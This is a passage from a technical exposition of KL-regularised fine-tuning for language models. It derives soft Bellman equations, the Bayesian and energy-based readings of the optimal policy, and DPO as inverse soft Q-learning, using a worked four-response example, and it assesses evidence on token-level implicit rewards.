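The exponential in the formula comes from the choice of KL divergence. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show that other measures of distance from a base distribution give other families of solutions, some with heavier tails and some that assign some options zero probability. Half the chi-squared divergence, Σ π_ref (π/π_ref − 1)²/2, gives an optimum that is linear in the reward, with negative values set to zero. With β = 1 in the four-response example, that policy produces AA 53% of the time, BA 32%, BB 15%, and AB never. Under a KL penalty, a finite reward can make a response rare but can't eliminate it.

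### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. For β = 1, their appendix treats exp(r) as a probability. If an inspector approves each response with probability exp(r), then π* is the distribution of the reference policy's responses given approval. For exp(r) to be a probability, rewards must be zero or less, but subtracting a constant from every reward can ensure that without changing π*, because Z absorbs the constant. For instance, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, π* is the reference policy's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

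In the four-response example, subtracting log 9 gives approval probabilities of 1 for AA, 1/9 for AB, 4/9 for BA and 2/9 for BB. Rejection sampling draws responses from the reference and keeps only the approved ones. On average, it keeps four draws in nine, and 9/16 of those kept are AA. This produces the optimal policy's responses without any training. Korbak and colleagues list this kind of filtering as the simplest alternative to fine-tuning.

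They go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term. Methods that minimise a different divergence from the same kind of target work comparably well, although they don't maximise a reward at all. On this view, RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution. Since the algebra above turns one objective into the other, no experiment on RLHF could tell the two descriptions apart. The Bayesian description is still useful because it distinguishes choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly.

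But the word "evidence" fits only loosely, because the developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference it depends on how the data came about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result applies when developers restrict the divergence by stopping training early instead of using an explicit penalty, though it treats such limiting results as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

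Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not yet explain why expected reward in Anthropic's RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The closed form partly explains this. When β is large, the optimal policy gains about σ²/β in expected reward over the reference and has a KL divergence from it of about σ²/(2β²), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference. Eliminating β gives a gain of about σ√(2 KL). In the four-response example at β = 1, this predicts a gain of 0.613, and the true gain is 0.600. However, the calculation compares optimal policies for different values of β, and a training run need not pass through those policies.

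### Token by token

A language model generates a response one token at a time, so we need the optimal policy for each token. The penalty is a sum of per-token penalties because log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens. Let V*(s) be the largest total of future reward minus future penalty that any policy can achieve from state s. It is zero once the response has ended. If responses have a maximum length, each one has a last token, so the derivation can start there and work backwards.

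In a state where the next token must end the response, the policy has to choose probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) (r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)))

This is the whole-response problem with tokens in place of responses, so the same proof applies. The optimal probability of token a in state s is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β), and the value of s is β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β).

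One token earlier, choosing a earns r(s,a) and leads to the state s', from which the best continuation is worth V*(s'). What the policy does after s' has no effect on the other branches of the tree, so it should do the best it can there. Choosing a is therefore worth r(s,a) + V*(s') in total, before the penalty on a itself. Call this Q*(s,a). The policy now faces the same problem as before with Q* in place of r, and the same proof solves it again. Repeating the step all the way back to the prompt gives

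Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V*(s')

V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s,a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β)

The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The third line is the optimal policy, which raises a token's probability above the reference when the token's advantage, Q* − V*, is positive, and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

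Multiplying the token probabilities recovers the formula for whole responses. Take logarithms of the third line and substitute the first:

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s)

Add this up along a response. Each intermediate V* appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only V* at the prompt remains:

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V*(x)

This matches the earlier formula if V*(x) = β log Z(x), so the soft value of the prompt is β times the log of the normalising constant for whole responses.

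### Solving the example

With β = 1 and a reference that gives each token probability 1/2, we can calculate the soft values backward from the end of the response. After A, the exponentiated rewards of the two possible responses are 9 and 1, so the soft value is log(9/2 + 1/2) = log 5. After B, they are 4 and 2, so the soft value is log(4/2 + 2/2) = log 3. The first token has no reward of its own, so its soft Q-value is the soft value of the state it leads to, which is log 5 for A and log 3 for B. The soft value of the prompt is therefore log(5/2 + 3/2) = log 4.

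| State | V* | Token | Q* | Advantage | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | log 4 ≈ 1.386 | A | log 5 ≈ 1.609 | 0.223 | 0.625 |
| | | B | log 3 ≈ 1.099 | −0.288 | 0.375 |
| After A | log 5 ≈ 1.609 | A | log 9 ≈ 2.197 | 0.588 | 0.9 |
| | | B | log 1 = 0 | −1.609 | 0.1 |
| After B | log 3 ≈ 1.099 | A | log 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.667 |
| | | B | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.333 |

The products agree with the whole-response formula: 0.625 × 0.9 = 9/16 for AA, 0.625 × 0.1 = 1/16 for AB, 0.375 × 2/3 = 4/16 for BA and 0.375 × 1/3 = 2/16 for BB.

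Unlike the rewards, the soft Q-values show that A is the better first token, because the policy will almost always follow it with another A.

### Why a soft maximum

In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the value of a state is the value of its best action. Under a KL penalty, a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials, replaces the maximum because always choosing the best action incurs a penalty. In the state after A, the better token is worth 2.197. A policy that always chose it would incur a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.693, leaving a total of 1.504. Keeping a 10% chance of the worse token lowers the expected reward but lowers the penalty by more, so the total rises to 1.609.

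The soft value always lies between the average Q-value under the reference and the maximum. If the soft Q-value of any token goes up slightly, the soft value of the state goes up by that amount times the token's probability under π*. The optimal policy produces AB one time in 16, so raising the reward of AB by 0.01 adds about 0.0006 to the value of the prompt, whereas an ordinary maximum would not change.

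As β goes to 0, the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum and the first soft Bellman equation becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + max_a' Q(s',a')

provided that the reference gives every token some probability. This is the ordinary, undiscounted Bellman equation behind Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions by trial. In the four-response example, the value after A rises from log 5 to log 9 and the value after B from log 3 to log 4.

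A soft Q-value therefore depends on β and the reference as well as on the reward, and changing β can reverse which token is better. Suppose BB had the same reward as BA, with exp(r) = 4 for both. At β = 1, A would be the better first token, with a soft Q-value of log 5 against log 4 for B. The two would tie at β = 2, and B would be better at any higher β. A larger β increases the penalty for steering away from AB after an initial A, whereas no steering is needed after B because both continuations have the same reward.

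### Entropy or KL divergence

Some papers move β log π_ref into the reward and use an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The formula for the optimal policy then has no π_ref in front of the exponential. The soft Q-values include the added β log π_ref, but the soft values and the policy itself are unchanged.

| | KL convention | Entropy convention |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a token | r(s,a) | r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a\|s) |
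| Added to the reward | −β × KL divergence from π_ref | β × entropy |
| Optimal policy | π_ref exp((Q − V)/β) | exp((Q − V)/β) |
| Q for A at the prompt | log 5 ≈ 1.609 | log 2.5 ≈ 0.916 |
| V at the prompt | log 4 | log 4 |

Rafailov and colleagues use the entropy convention, as do Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *REAR*, a method for adapting a model's answers to a user's stated preferences without further training. Putting a Q-value from one convention into the other's policy formula counts the reference policy twice or leaves it out.

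Entropy regularisation without β log π_ref in the reward is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference only if all responses have the same length. Entropy is log n minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy over n tokens, so an entropy bonus adds β log n to the reward for every token written, on top of the KL penalty. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this is about 11.5β per token, which is a strong incentive to write long responses. Adding β log π_ref to the reward cancels this bonus, because for a uniform reference the term is exactly −β log n per token.

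### Where the formula came from

Language-model researchers took this policy from work on control. Rafailov and colleagues credit the token-level formula to Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis, which followed the maximum-entropy work on taxi routes. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, turned the formula into an algorithm called soft Q-learning and tested it on simulated swimming and walking robots. The algorithm repeatedly applies the two soft Bellman equations to an estimate of Q, and the paper proves that the estimates converge to the true values under mild conditions. A robot's actions are continuous, so the policy is hard to sample from even with the right Q-values, and Haarnoja and colleagues had to train a second network to do it. Sampling is easy for a language model because there is a finite list of tokens.

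Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the telescoping sum holds along every path, including paths that a good policy would rarely take. In the KL convention, and without discounting, their path consistency condition is

V*(s_1) − V*(s_t) = Σ_i (r(s_i,a_i) − β log(π*(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i)))

where i runs from 1 to t − 1. The worst response in the example shows how it works. AB earns no reward, but its log-ratios are 0.223 and −1.609, so the right-hand side is 1.386. That is log 4, the value of the prompt, just as it would be for AA. Ordinary Q-values have no such property, because the rewards that follow a bad action say little about the value of acting well. Nachum and colleagues also prove a converse: a policy and a value function that satisfy the one-step condition for every state and action must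 be the optimal ones. A learner can thus train on anyone's trajectories by shrinking the violations. Their paper uses the entropy convention, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a follow-up method, Trust-PCL, that penalises relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. The same condition makes it possible to read a reward off a trained policy, which is the basis of DPO.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the soft values from probability theory by extending the inspector's approval to single steps. Working backwards from the end, he computes for each state the probability that every step from there on is approved. The logarithms of these probabilities are the soft values. After A in the example, a continuation drawn from the reference is approved with probability (1 + 1/9)/2 = 5/9. Taking the logarithm and adding back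 the log 9 that was subtracted from the rewards gives log 5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved response began with A is (1/2 × 5/9)/(4/9) = 5/8, or 0.625. Levine assumes a uniform reference and notes that any other can go into the reward, which is the entropy convention again. Inference and optimal control match exactly here because appending a token has only one possible result; random transitions would require a correction.

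### Next-token models and energy-based models

An energy-based model gives every complete response a score R and assigns it a probability proportional to exp(R). A next-token model scores each possible next token given the text so far, and normalises these scores (the logits) at each step. The logits seem to account for only one token ahead, while R depends on the whole response. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is an energy-based model with R = r/β + log π_ref, but developers want a next-token model that behaves like it.

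Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, a paper revised in May 2026, prove that the two kinds of model correspond one to one. Write the score of a response as a sum of token scores r(s,a), putting everything on the last token if there is no natural way to divide it. With β = 1 and no separate reference, the logits q that reproduce the energy-based model are

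q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_q(s'), where V_q(s') = log Σ_a' exp(q(s',a'))

For the end-of-sequence token, q equals r. This definition of q is the soft Bellman equation in the entropy convention, and an appendix adds a reference policy to derive the KL version. Subtracting V_q(s') from q recovers r, so each set of token scores corresponds to exactly one set of logits, and vice versa. Different logits can still produce the same probabilities, because adding a constant to all the logits in one state doesn't change the probabilities there.

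Blondel and colleagues derive the equation from the chain rule of probability, without assuming that anyone is maximising a reward. They sum the energy-based model's probabilities over the last token to get the probability of each shorter text, then divide to get the conditional probability of the last token, and repeat for each earlier token. The terms in these divisions are the soft values. In general reinforcement learning, where an agent can return to the same state, researchers usually need a discount factor below 1 to guarantee that a soft Bellman equation has a unique solution. A tree of texts with a maximum length doesn't need one, because calculating backward from the last token gives the solution directly.

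Blondel and colleagues use this result to argue that a next-token model with the right logits already takes the future into account, since V_q(s') sums over every possible continuation. They are responding to researchers who have argued that training on next-token prediction makes models short-sighted, because it doesn't pass information about later tokens back to earlier ones. They also prove that, with unlimited capacity, training a next-token model to predict example responses reaches the same minimum loss as fitting an energy-based model to them. They checked this on synthetic data with vocabularies and lengths small enough to compute every sum exactly. A Transformer that scored whole sequences and one that predicted next tokens converged to the same loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. They conclude that if models plan badly, the cause is the difficulty of reaching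 the minimum rather than the objective itself.

The plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* makes the stronger claim that a model that predicts the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response in advance. The "as if" is needed because the theorem concerns the model's output probabilities, not the computation that produces them. A lookup table containing 0.625 for A at the prompt would have the right lookahead in this sense without computing anything about what follows A. The theorem shows that generating one token at a time doesn't rule out lookahead, but we would have to study a given network to find out whether it has learned to look ahead.

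The paper's guarantee for imperfect models is also loose. If no logit is off by more than ε, the KL divergence between the next-token model and its target is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length. With errors of up to 0.01 over 1,000 tokens, the bound is 20, which would allow the two models to differ almost completely. Typical errors may partly cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the logits must both score the next token and summarise all possible futures, and that a network has to compute them from the past alone. The paper leaves open how much harder this is than scoring finished texts.

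### The cost of computing it

The optimal policy is hard to compute even though we have a formula for it. A computer can pick a token almost instantly given the soft Q-values for a state, but each soft Q-value contains a soft value that sums over all continuations. According to Blondel and colleagues, converting scores for whole responses into logits takes on the order of V^T operations, where V is the vocabulary size and T is the response length. The opposite conversion, along one response, takes about V × T. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the first conversion takes about 10^500 operations and the second about 10 million. This difference explains why developers train a network to approximate the optimal policy instead of calculating it.

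Estimating Z by sampling from the reference can fail, because the average that defines Z can depend on responses the reference hardly ever produces. Suppose a problem has a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reference answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and β is 0.1. Each correct answer then has a weight of exp(10) ≈ 22,000. The true value of Z is about 23, and the optimal policy answers correctly 96% of the time. But a developer who draws 100 responses from the reference has a 90% chance of seeing no correct answer, and would then estimate Z as 1 and conclude that no policy could improve on the reference. Rejection sampling would work here, but it would need nearly 1,000 draws for each response it keeps.

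### Rewards from any source

Neither proof depends on where the reward comes from. The formulas hold whether the reward is fitted to careful comparisons, fitted to careless ones, or made up of random numbers, so we can't conclude from them that it describes anybody's preferences. The argument for that claim depends entirely on the choice model in the first half of RLHF.

When rewards are verifiable, a program returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so there is no inverse step, but the optimal policy has the same form. Tan and Hong apply it to this case, with the instruction-tuned model as the reference. The optimal policy multiplies that model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β) and preserves the relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones. When β is very small, the policy is close to the instruction-tuned model's distribution conditioned on the answer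 being correct.

Tan and Hong also describe an idealised form of training that follows a natural gradient flow. At each moment, the policy is optimal for some β larger than the developer's chosen value, and this effective β falls towards that value during training. On the problem with one correct answer in 1,000, the policy would be only 13% accurate when the effective β reached 0.2, and 96% accurate at 0.1. Such a policy also has soft values and soft Q-values, which measure the prospects of passing a test. The reward reflects only the preferences of the people who wrote the checker and chose the problems.

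## Direct preference optimisation as inverse soft Q-learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to solve for the reward, then uses the result to fit a language model directly to comparisons. The original derivation treats a whole response as one action. A second derivation, published a year later, treats each token as an action and connects DPO to soft Q-values.

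### From the closed form to a loss function

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the logarithm of the optimal policy and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

This looks useless at first, because Z(x) is as hard to compute as it was before. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. It cancels:

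P(y₁ ≻ y₀ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)))

A language model can easily compute every probability on the right. The developer therefore puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and adjusts it until the labelers' picks are as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, with the reward model's output replaced by the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref). The same cancellation works for rankings under the Plackett–Luce model.

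A gradient step on this loss raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x). As with a reward model, the step is larger when the current model assigns a lower probability to the labeler's choice. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues raised the probability of preferred summaries and lowered that of the others without this weighting, the model wrote long strings of the word "when".

A reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) can express any preferences that other rewards can. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the implicit form, provided that β is positive and the reference gives every response some probability. This is the reward for which Z(x) equals 1. In the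 example, subtracting log 4 from every reward produces it, giving 0.811 for AA, −1.386 for AB, 0 for BA and −0.693 for BB.

In one of the original DPO experiments, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier replaced the human judge, so the true reward was known. At every level of KL divergence from the reference policy, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so the gap must come from how closely each one approached it.

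### The token-level derivation

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues start from the soft Bellman equation instead. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s')

Adding this up along a response gives the same telescoping sum as before, with each advantage written as β times a log-ratio:

Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = V*(x) + Σ_t β log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t))

The soft values of intermediate states cancel within each response rather than between responses, because two responses to the same prompt soon pass through different states. The only soft value left in each response's total reward is V*(x), which is the same for both and drops out when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one total from the other. The result is the DPO loss, with each log-ratio written as a sum over tokens.

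| Response | First token | Second token | Sum | r − V*(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.223 | 0.588 | 0.811 | log 9 − log 4 |
| AB | 0.223 | −1.609 | −1.386 | log 1 − log 4 |
| BA | −0.288 | 0.288 | 0 | log 4 − log 4 |
| BB | −0.288 | −0.405 | −0.693 | log 2 − log 4 |

With the log-ratios in the table, the probability that AA beats BA is σ(0.811 − 0) = 9/13. With the original rewards it is σ(2.197 − 1.386), which is also 9/13.

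The token-level derivation shows that, at the optimum, β times a token's log-ratio is the token's advantage. It also shows that the loss is the same however the reward is spread over the tokens, so the reward needn't arrive at the end. The derivation doesn't lead to a new algorithm, since the DPO loss could already be split into per-token terms.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use an entropy convention that adds the term −β log π_ref to the inverted equation, giving r = Q* − β log π_ref − V*(s'), but the log-ratios are the same.

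### The lemma and the theorem

Lemma 1 of the 2024 paper states that rewards and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one to one in the token-level decision process, a result Blondel and colleagues later proved in terms of energy-based models. Two different rewards can't share a Q-function, which can be shown by working back from the ends of the responses to the first place where the rewards differ. The rewards after that point are identical, so the soft values are too, and the Q-values at that point differ by exactly as much as the rewards do. Conversely, the inverted Bellman equation gives a reward for any Q-function.

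Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This holds even for a network with random weights, so the lemma does not establish that the reward resembles anyone's preferences. Evidence for that has to come from the training data and from tests of the trained model.

The lemma is also about Q-functions, which a model's probabilities determine only up to a constant in each state. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), which extends the logits-as-Q reading to supervised fine-tuning, writes the gap between logits and Q-values as an unknown function of the state. The log-ratio doesn't depend on that function, because it gives only the advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, blurs the distinction between advantage and Q-value by describing the log-ratio as corresponding to a soft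 Q-value. For the first token of AA, the soft Q-value is 1.609 and the advantage is 0.223. The two rank tokens identically within a state, but only the Q-value measures how good the prospects are, so log-ratios from different states can't be compared as if they were Q-values.

Theorem 1 says that, for any reference policy and any β > 0, the token reward β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) can represent every class of rewards consistent with Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce. A class here is larger than in the whole-response version. Two token rewards belong to the same class if they differ by potential shaping, Φ(s') − Φ(s). The proof takes any reward r and finds its optimal policy, whose scaled log-ratio is

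β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s)

This is r shaped with V* as the potential. Shaping does not change the optimal policy, and because the sum telescopes, it does not change preferences between finished responses either.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues take this to mean that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any per-token reward, but DPO does not necessarily recover the reward itself. In the example, AA's true rewards are 0 for the first token and 2.197 for the second, while its log-ratios are 0.223 and 0.588, and both sets of values fit the same choices.

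### What the proofs need

Besides labelers who follow the choice model and a policy that reaches the minimum of the loss, the derivations rely on several conditions.

- The next state is certain. If chance could lead to several next states, the Bellman equation would contain the average of their soft values, and that average would not cancel against the soft value of the state that happened to follow.
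- No state repeats within a response. This is what allows the backward calculation in Lemma 1 to finish without a discount factor. The cancellation in the loss needs only certainty about the next state, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) accordingly analyses DPO in deterministic environments beyond text, such as robotics.
- The soft value is zero at the end. The fragments A and B have both earned nothing so far, but their log-ratios are 0.223 and −0.288. Applied to these fragments, the DPO formula would predict that labelers prefer A 62.5% of the time, because each log-ratio still contains the soft value of the unfinished text.
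- Both responses answer the same prompt. Otherwise the difference between the two prompts' soft values stays in the formula.
- β is known. Someone who reads rewards off a finished policy with twice the right β gets reward differences that are twice too large. In training, a developer who fits the example's choices with β = 0.5 instead of 1 ends up with a policy that answers AA 79% of the time instead of 56%.
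- The reference gives every response some probability. A log-ratio with zero in the denominator has no finite value.

Text generation without tools meets the first two conditions by construction, and standard comparison data usually meet the next two. This combination is rare outside text, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found one other case in image diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. If an action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image, each action has only one possible result, and a step counter in the state keeps states from repeating.

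### Forerunners

The inverted Bellman equation came from robotics and game playing. IRL from demonstrations usually alternates between adjusting a reward and finding the best policy for it, often as an unstable contest between two networks. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced both networks with a single Q-function. A softmax over the Q-values gives the policy, and an "inverse soft Bellman operator" gives the reward:

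r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]

where γ is the discount factor and the average covers the possible next states. They proved that, for any fixed policy, this relation between rewards and Q-functions is one to one when γ is below 1. The learner can then search over Q-functions alone, which turns the contest into an ordinary maximisation with a single optimum. On Atari games, Garg and colleagues report scores three to seven times those of earlier methods with a third of the interaction. They also found that the rewards they read off the Q-function correlated strongly with the true ones. Language-model researchers seldom have a true reward to make that check against.

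*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) put the same expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fitted a Q-function to comparisons between clips of simulated robots. The clips could start and end anywhere, so the soft values didn't cancel, and the method had to keep estimating them with a reinforcement-learning update. It also needed a penalty on the size of the implicit rewards, because adding a constant to every reward raises the Q-values without changing the predicted choices. Without the penalty, the estimates might keep climbing. An appendix shows that DPO, which came out in the same month, is a special case. In a one-step problem there is no next state, so Q equals r, and the only remaining soft value is that of the shared starting point, which cancels.

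*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) is the closest related work in notation. It uses the KL convention and derives r = α log(q/p) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')], where q is the policy, p is the prior and α corresponds to β. The log-ratio is therefore a shaped version of the reward, and the paper calls it "coherent" because the policy used to form the ratio is optimal for that reward. The method first copies the demonstrations by supervised learning, then uses the log-ratio of the resulting policy to the prior as a reward and improves the policy by reinforcement learning.

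Watson and colleagues also specify that a sensible log-ratio should be zero or positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero in states that the demonstrations never reached. The last requirement holds only if the policy returns to the prior outside the data, and they chose network architectures to make it do so. DPO has no comparable safeguard. Fine-tuning a language model on some texts also changes its probabilities on others, so its log-ratios on unfamiliar text can take any value.

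Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues removed the discount factor and the reinforcement-learning loop that these methods use. They could do this because every soft value cancels when complete answers to the same prompt are compared.

### Credit for single tokens

If a log-ratio is an advantage, a model trained only on preferences between whole responses should also learn something about which tokens led to those preferences. In the table above, the second token of AB has an advantage of −1.609 because choosing it rules out AA. The first token still has an advantage of 0.223, even though AB is the worst of the four responses.

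Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 wonders whether to negotiate an offer of $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to 250k and the position from entry-level to management, and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The two errors stood out, and the colours changed little elsewhere, even on the text between them. Two further examples, with an invented "busted knee" and an invented "iPhone", gave similar results.

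This is encouraging, but three coloured summaries illustrate the effect without measuring it, and training may merely have made the model more confident. If it had squared the odds between any two tokens, a salary that was 500 times less probable than the correct one under the reference model would have a log-ratio lower by log 500 ≈ 6.2, even if the comparisons had taught the model nothing about salaries. Ruling this out would require testing errors that are plausible under the reference model.

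There is also a theoretical reason for caution, because the DPO loss depends only on the totals for whole responses, while the way a total divides among tokens depends on responses that the data may not contain. Suppose labelers in the example only compare AA with BA. A policy that produces AA, AB, BA and BB with probabilities 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 fits those choices perfectly, since 0.45/0.20 = 9/4. Its log-ratios for the two tokens of AA are 0.336 and 0.251, so most of the credit goes to the first token, whereas the optimal policy gives most of it to the second. The credit within AA is misplaced because the policy is wrong about AB, which labelers never compared with anything.

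Later tests have mostly been less favourable to the token-level reading. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) provides the most direct test, using ProcessBench, a set of worked solutions in which the task is to find the faulty step. Reward models trained with DPO were competitive at picking the best of several complete answers, but they were worse at locating errors than models supervised directly on the value of partial solutions. With a small Qwen3 model, the paper's own method beat the DPO reward model by 11.3 points of F1, a score that combines missed errors and false alarms. Some of the gap may be due to formatting, which differs between ProcessBench and the training data. Still, one would expect this pattern if training fits an answer's total reward but only loosely determines how that reward is divided among tokens.

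*Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the split also changes during training. Over a DPO run, the ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward gradually approached the final ranking, but the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end. A coloured summary would therefore look different depending on when the developer stopped training. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a counterpart to the Reddit examples, a response pair on which DPO's token rewards are imprecise and a modified method puts more weight on the critical words. This single example comes from proponents of a rival method, so it is no better as evidence than the three from proponents of DPO.

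*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar problem with log-ratio rewards that come from checking final answers: they are noisy, and they fit the training data but often generalise poorly. Researchers still build on the per-token split, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) uses it to score the risk of individual tokens during training. The split requires only the product rule for probabilities, and a method like this can be useful even if the log-ratios estimate advantages poorly.

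### The implicit reward on whole responses

The total implicit reward for a response can also be inaccurate. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained pairs of reward models from six language models of one to eight billion parameters. Both models in a pair started from the same language model and were trained on the same comparisons with the same loss. One used the implicit reward, and the other was an explicit reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text. When they paraphrased or translated the test responses, the explicit models usually ranked them more accurately. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not cover, the implicit models did as well or better.

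Their explanation is that an implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one response may not raise it for a paraphrase, and may even lower it. The inverse reading of DPO treats this reward as a description of what labelers want. Labelers presumably care mostly about what a response means, so the description is poor to the extent that the reward changes with the wording.

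Razin and colleagues also tested a popular rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The models had to tell valid Hamiltonian cycles from invalid ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit one, yet it generated no valid cycles.

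The closed form explains how this can happen. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a valid cycle once in a trillion attempts, a policy with a perfect ranking may still find one only about once in 45 million. Recovering a good reward from a policy is therefore not evidence that the policy can generate responses that score well under it.

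### Searching with the policy

Several systems improve a model's answers by searching over possible continuations, with one network to score finished text and another to estimate the value of unfinished text. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that a DPO policy makes both networks unnecessary. Suppose a search extends the prompt by K tokens and looks for the extension with the highest sum of r + β log π_ref, plus the soft value of the state it ends in. Substituting the inverted Bellman equation makes the intermediate soft values cancel:

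Σ_t (r(s_t,a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t)) + V*(s_{K+1}) = V*(x) + β Σ_t log π*(a_t|s_t)

V*(x) is the same for every extension, so the highest-scoring extension is the one that the optimal policy makes most probable. Because the score includes β log π_ref, a response that is very common under the reference can beat a rare one with a higher reward. To search for reward alone, one would rank finished responses by the log-ratio instead.

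Beam search looks for probable text without much computation. It extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable few, called beams, after each token. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out Reddit posts with the summaries people had preferred. Using 5 beams instead of one raised the model's win rates by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, even though GPT-4 is known to favour longer responses. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

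The gain is probably real, since the standard error of a win rate on 256 prompts is about 3 percentage points. But the gain is weak evidence for the theory. Beam search finds more probable text in any language model, and each model is optimal for some reward, so the equivalence would hold whatever the experiment showed. Comparing one beam with five in DPO models can't separate the benefit of a learned reward from the benefit of avoiding unlucky samples.

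The growth in length is also odd. Each added token can only lower a text's probability, so an exact search for the most probable response should, if anything, favour short responses. Many implementations compensate by ranking beams on their average log-probability per token. This may explain the long summaries, but the derivation does not use that average.

The same reasoning applies to proxy tuning, which uses a small model to adjust a large one. The developer trains the small model on preferences, computes the log-ratio of each token's probability after training to its probability before, and uses these log-ratios to reweight the large model's token probabilities. If the log-ratios are advantages, they in effect indicate which tokens improve the large model's prospects of a high reward. The developer can also multiply the log-ratios to strengthen the effect, but the result only approximates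 that of a smaller β. In the four-response example, doubling every token's log-ratio gives a policy that answers AA 73% of the time, while halving β gives 79%. The results differ because the advantages contain soft values for the old β, and doubling the advantages doesn't update those values.

### Falling likelihoods

DPO training often makes the preferred responses less probable. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and both can fall while the gap widens. It surprised people who expected training on good examples to make them more likely.

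Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that some decline is what the theory predicts. For any policy π, the average implicit reward over the reference's own output is

E[β log(π/π_ref)] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

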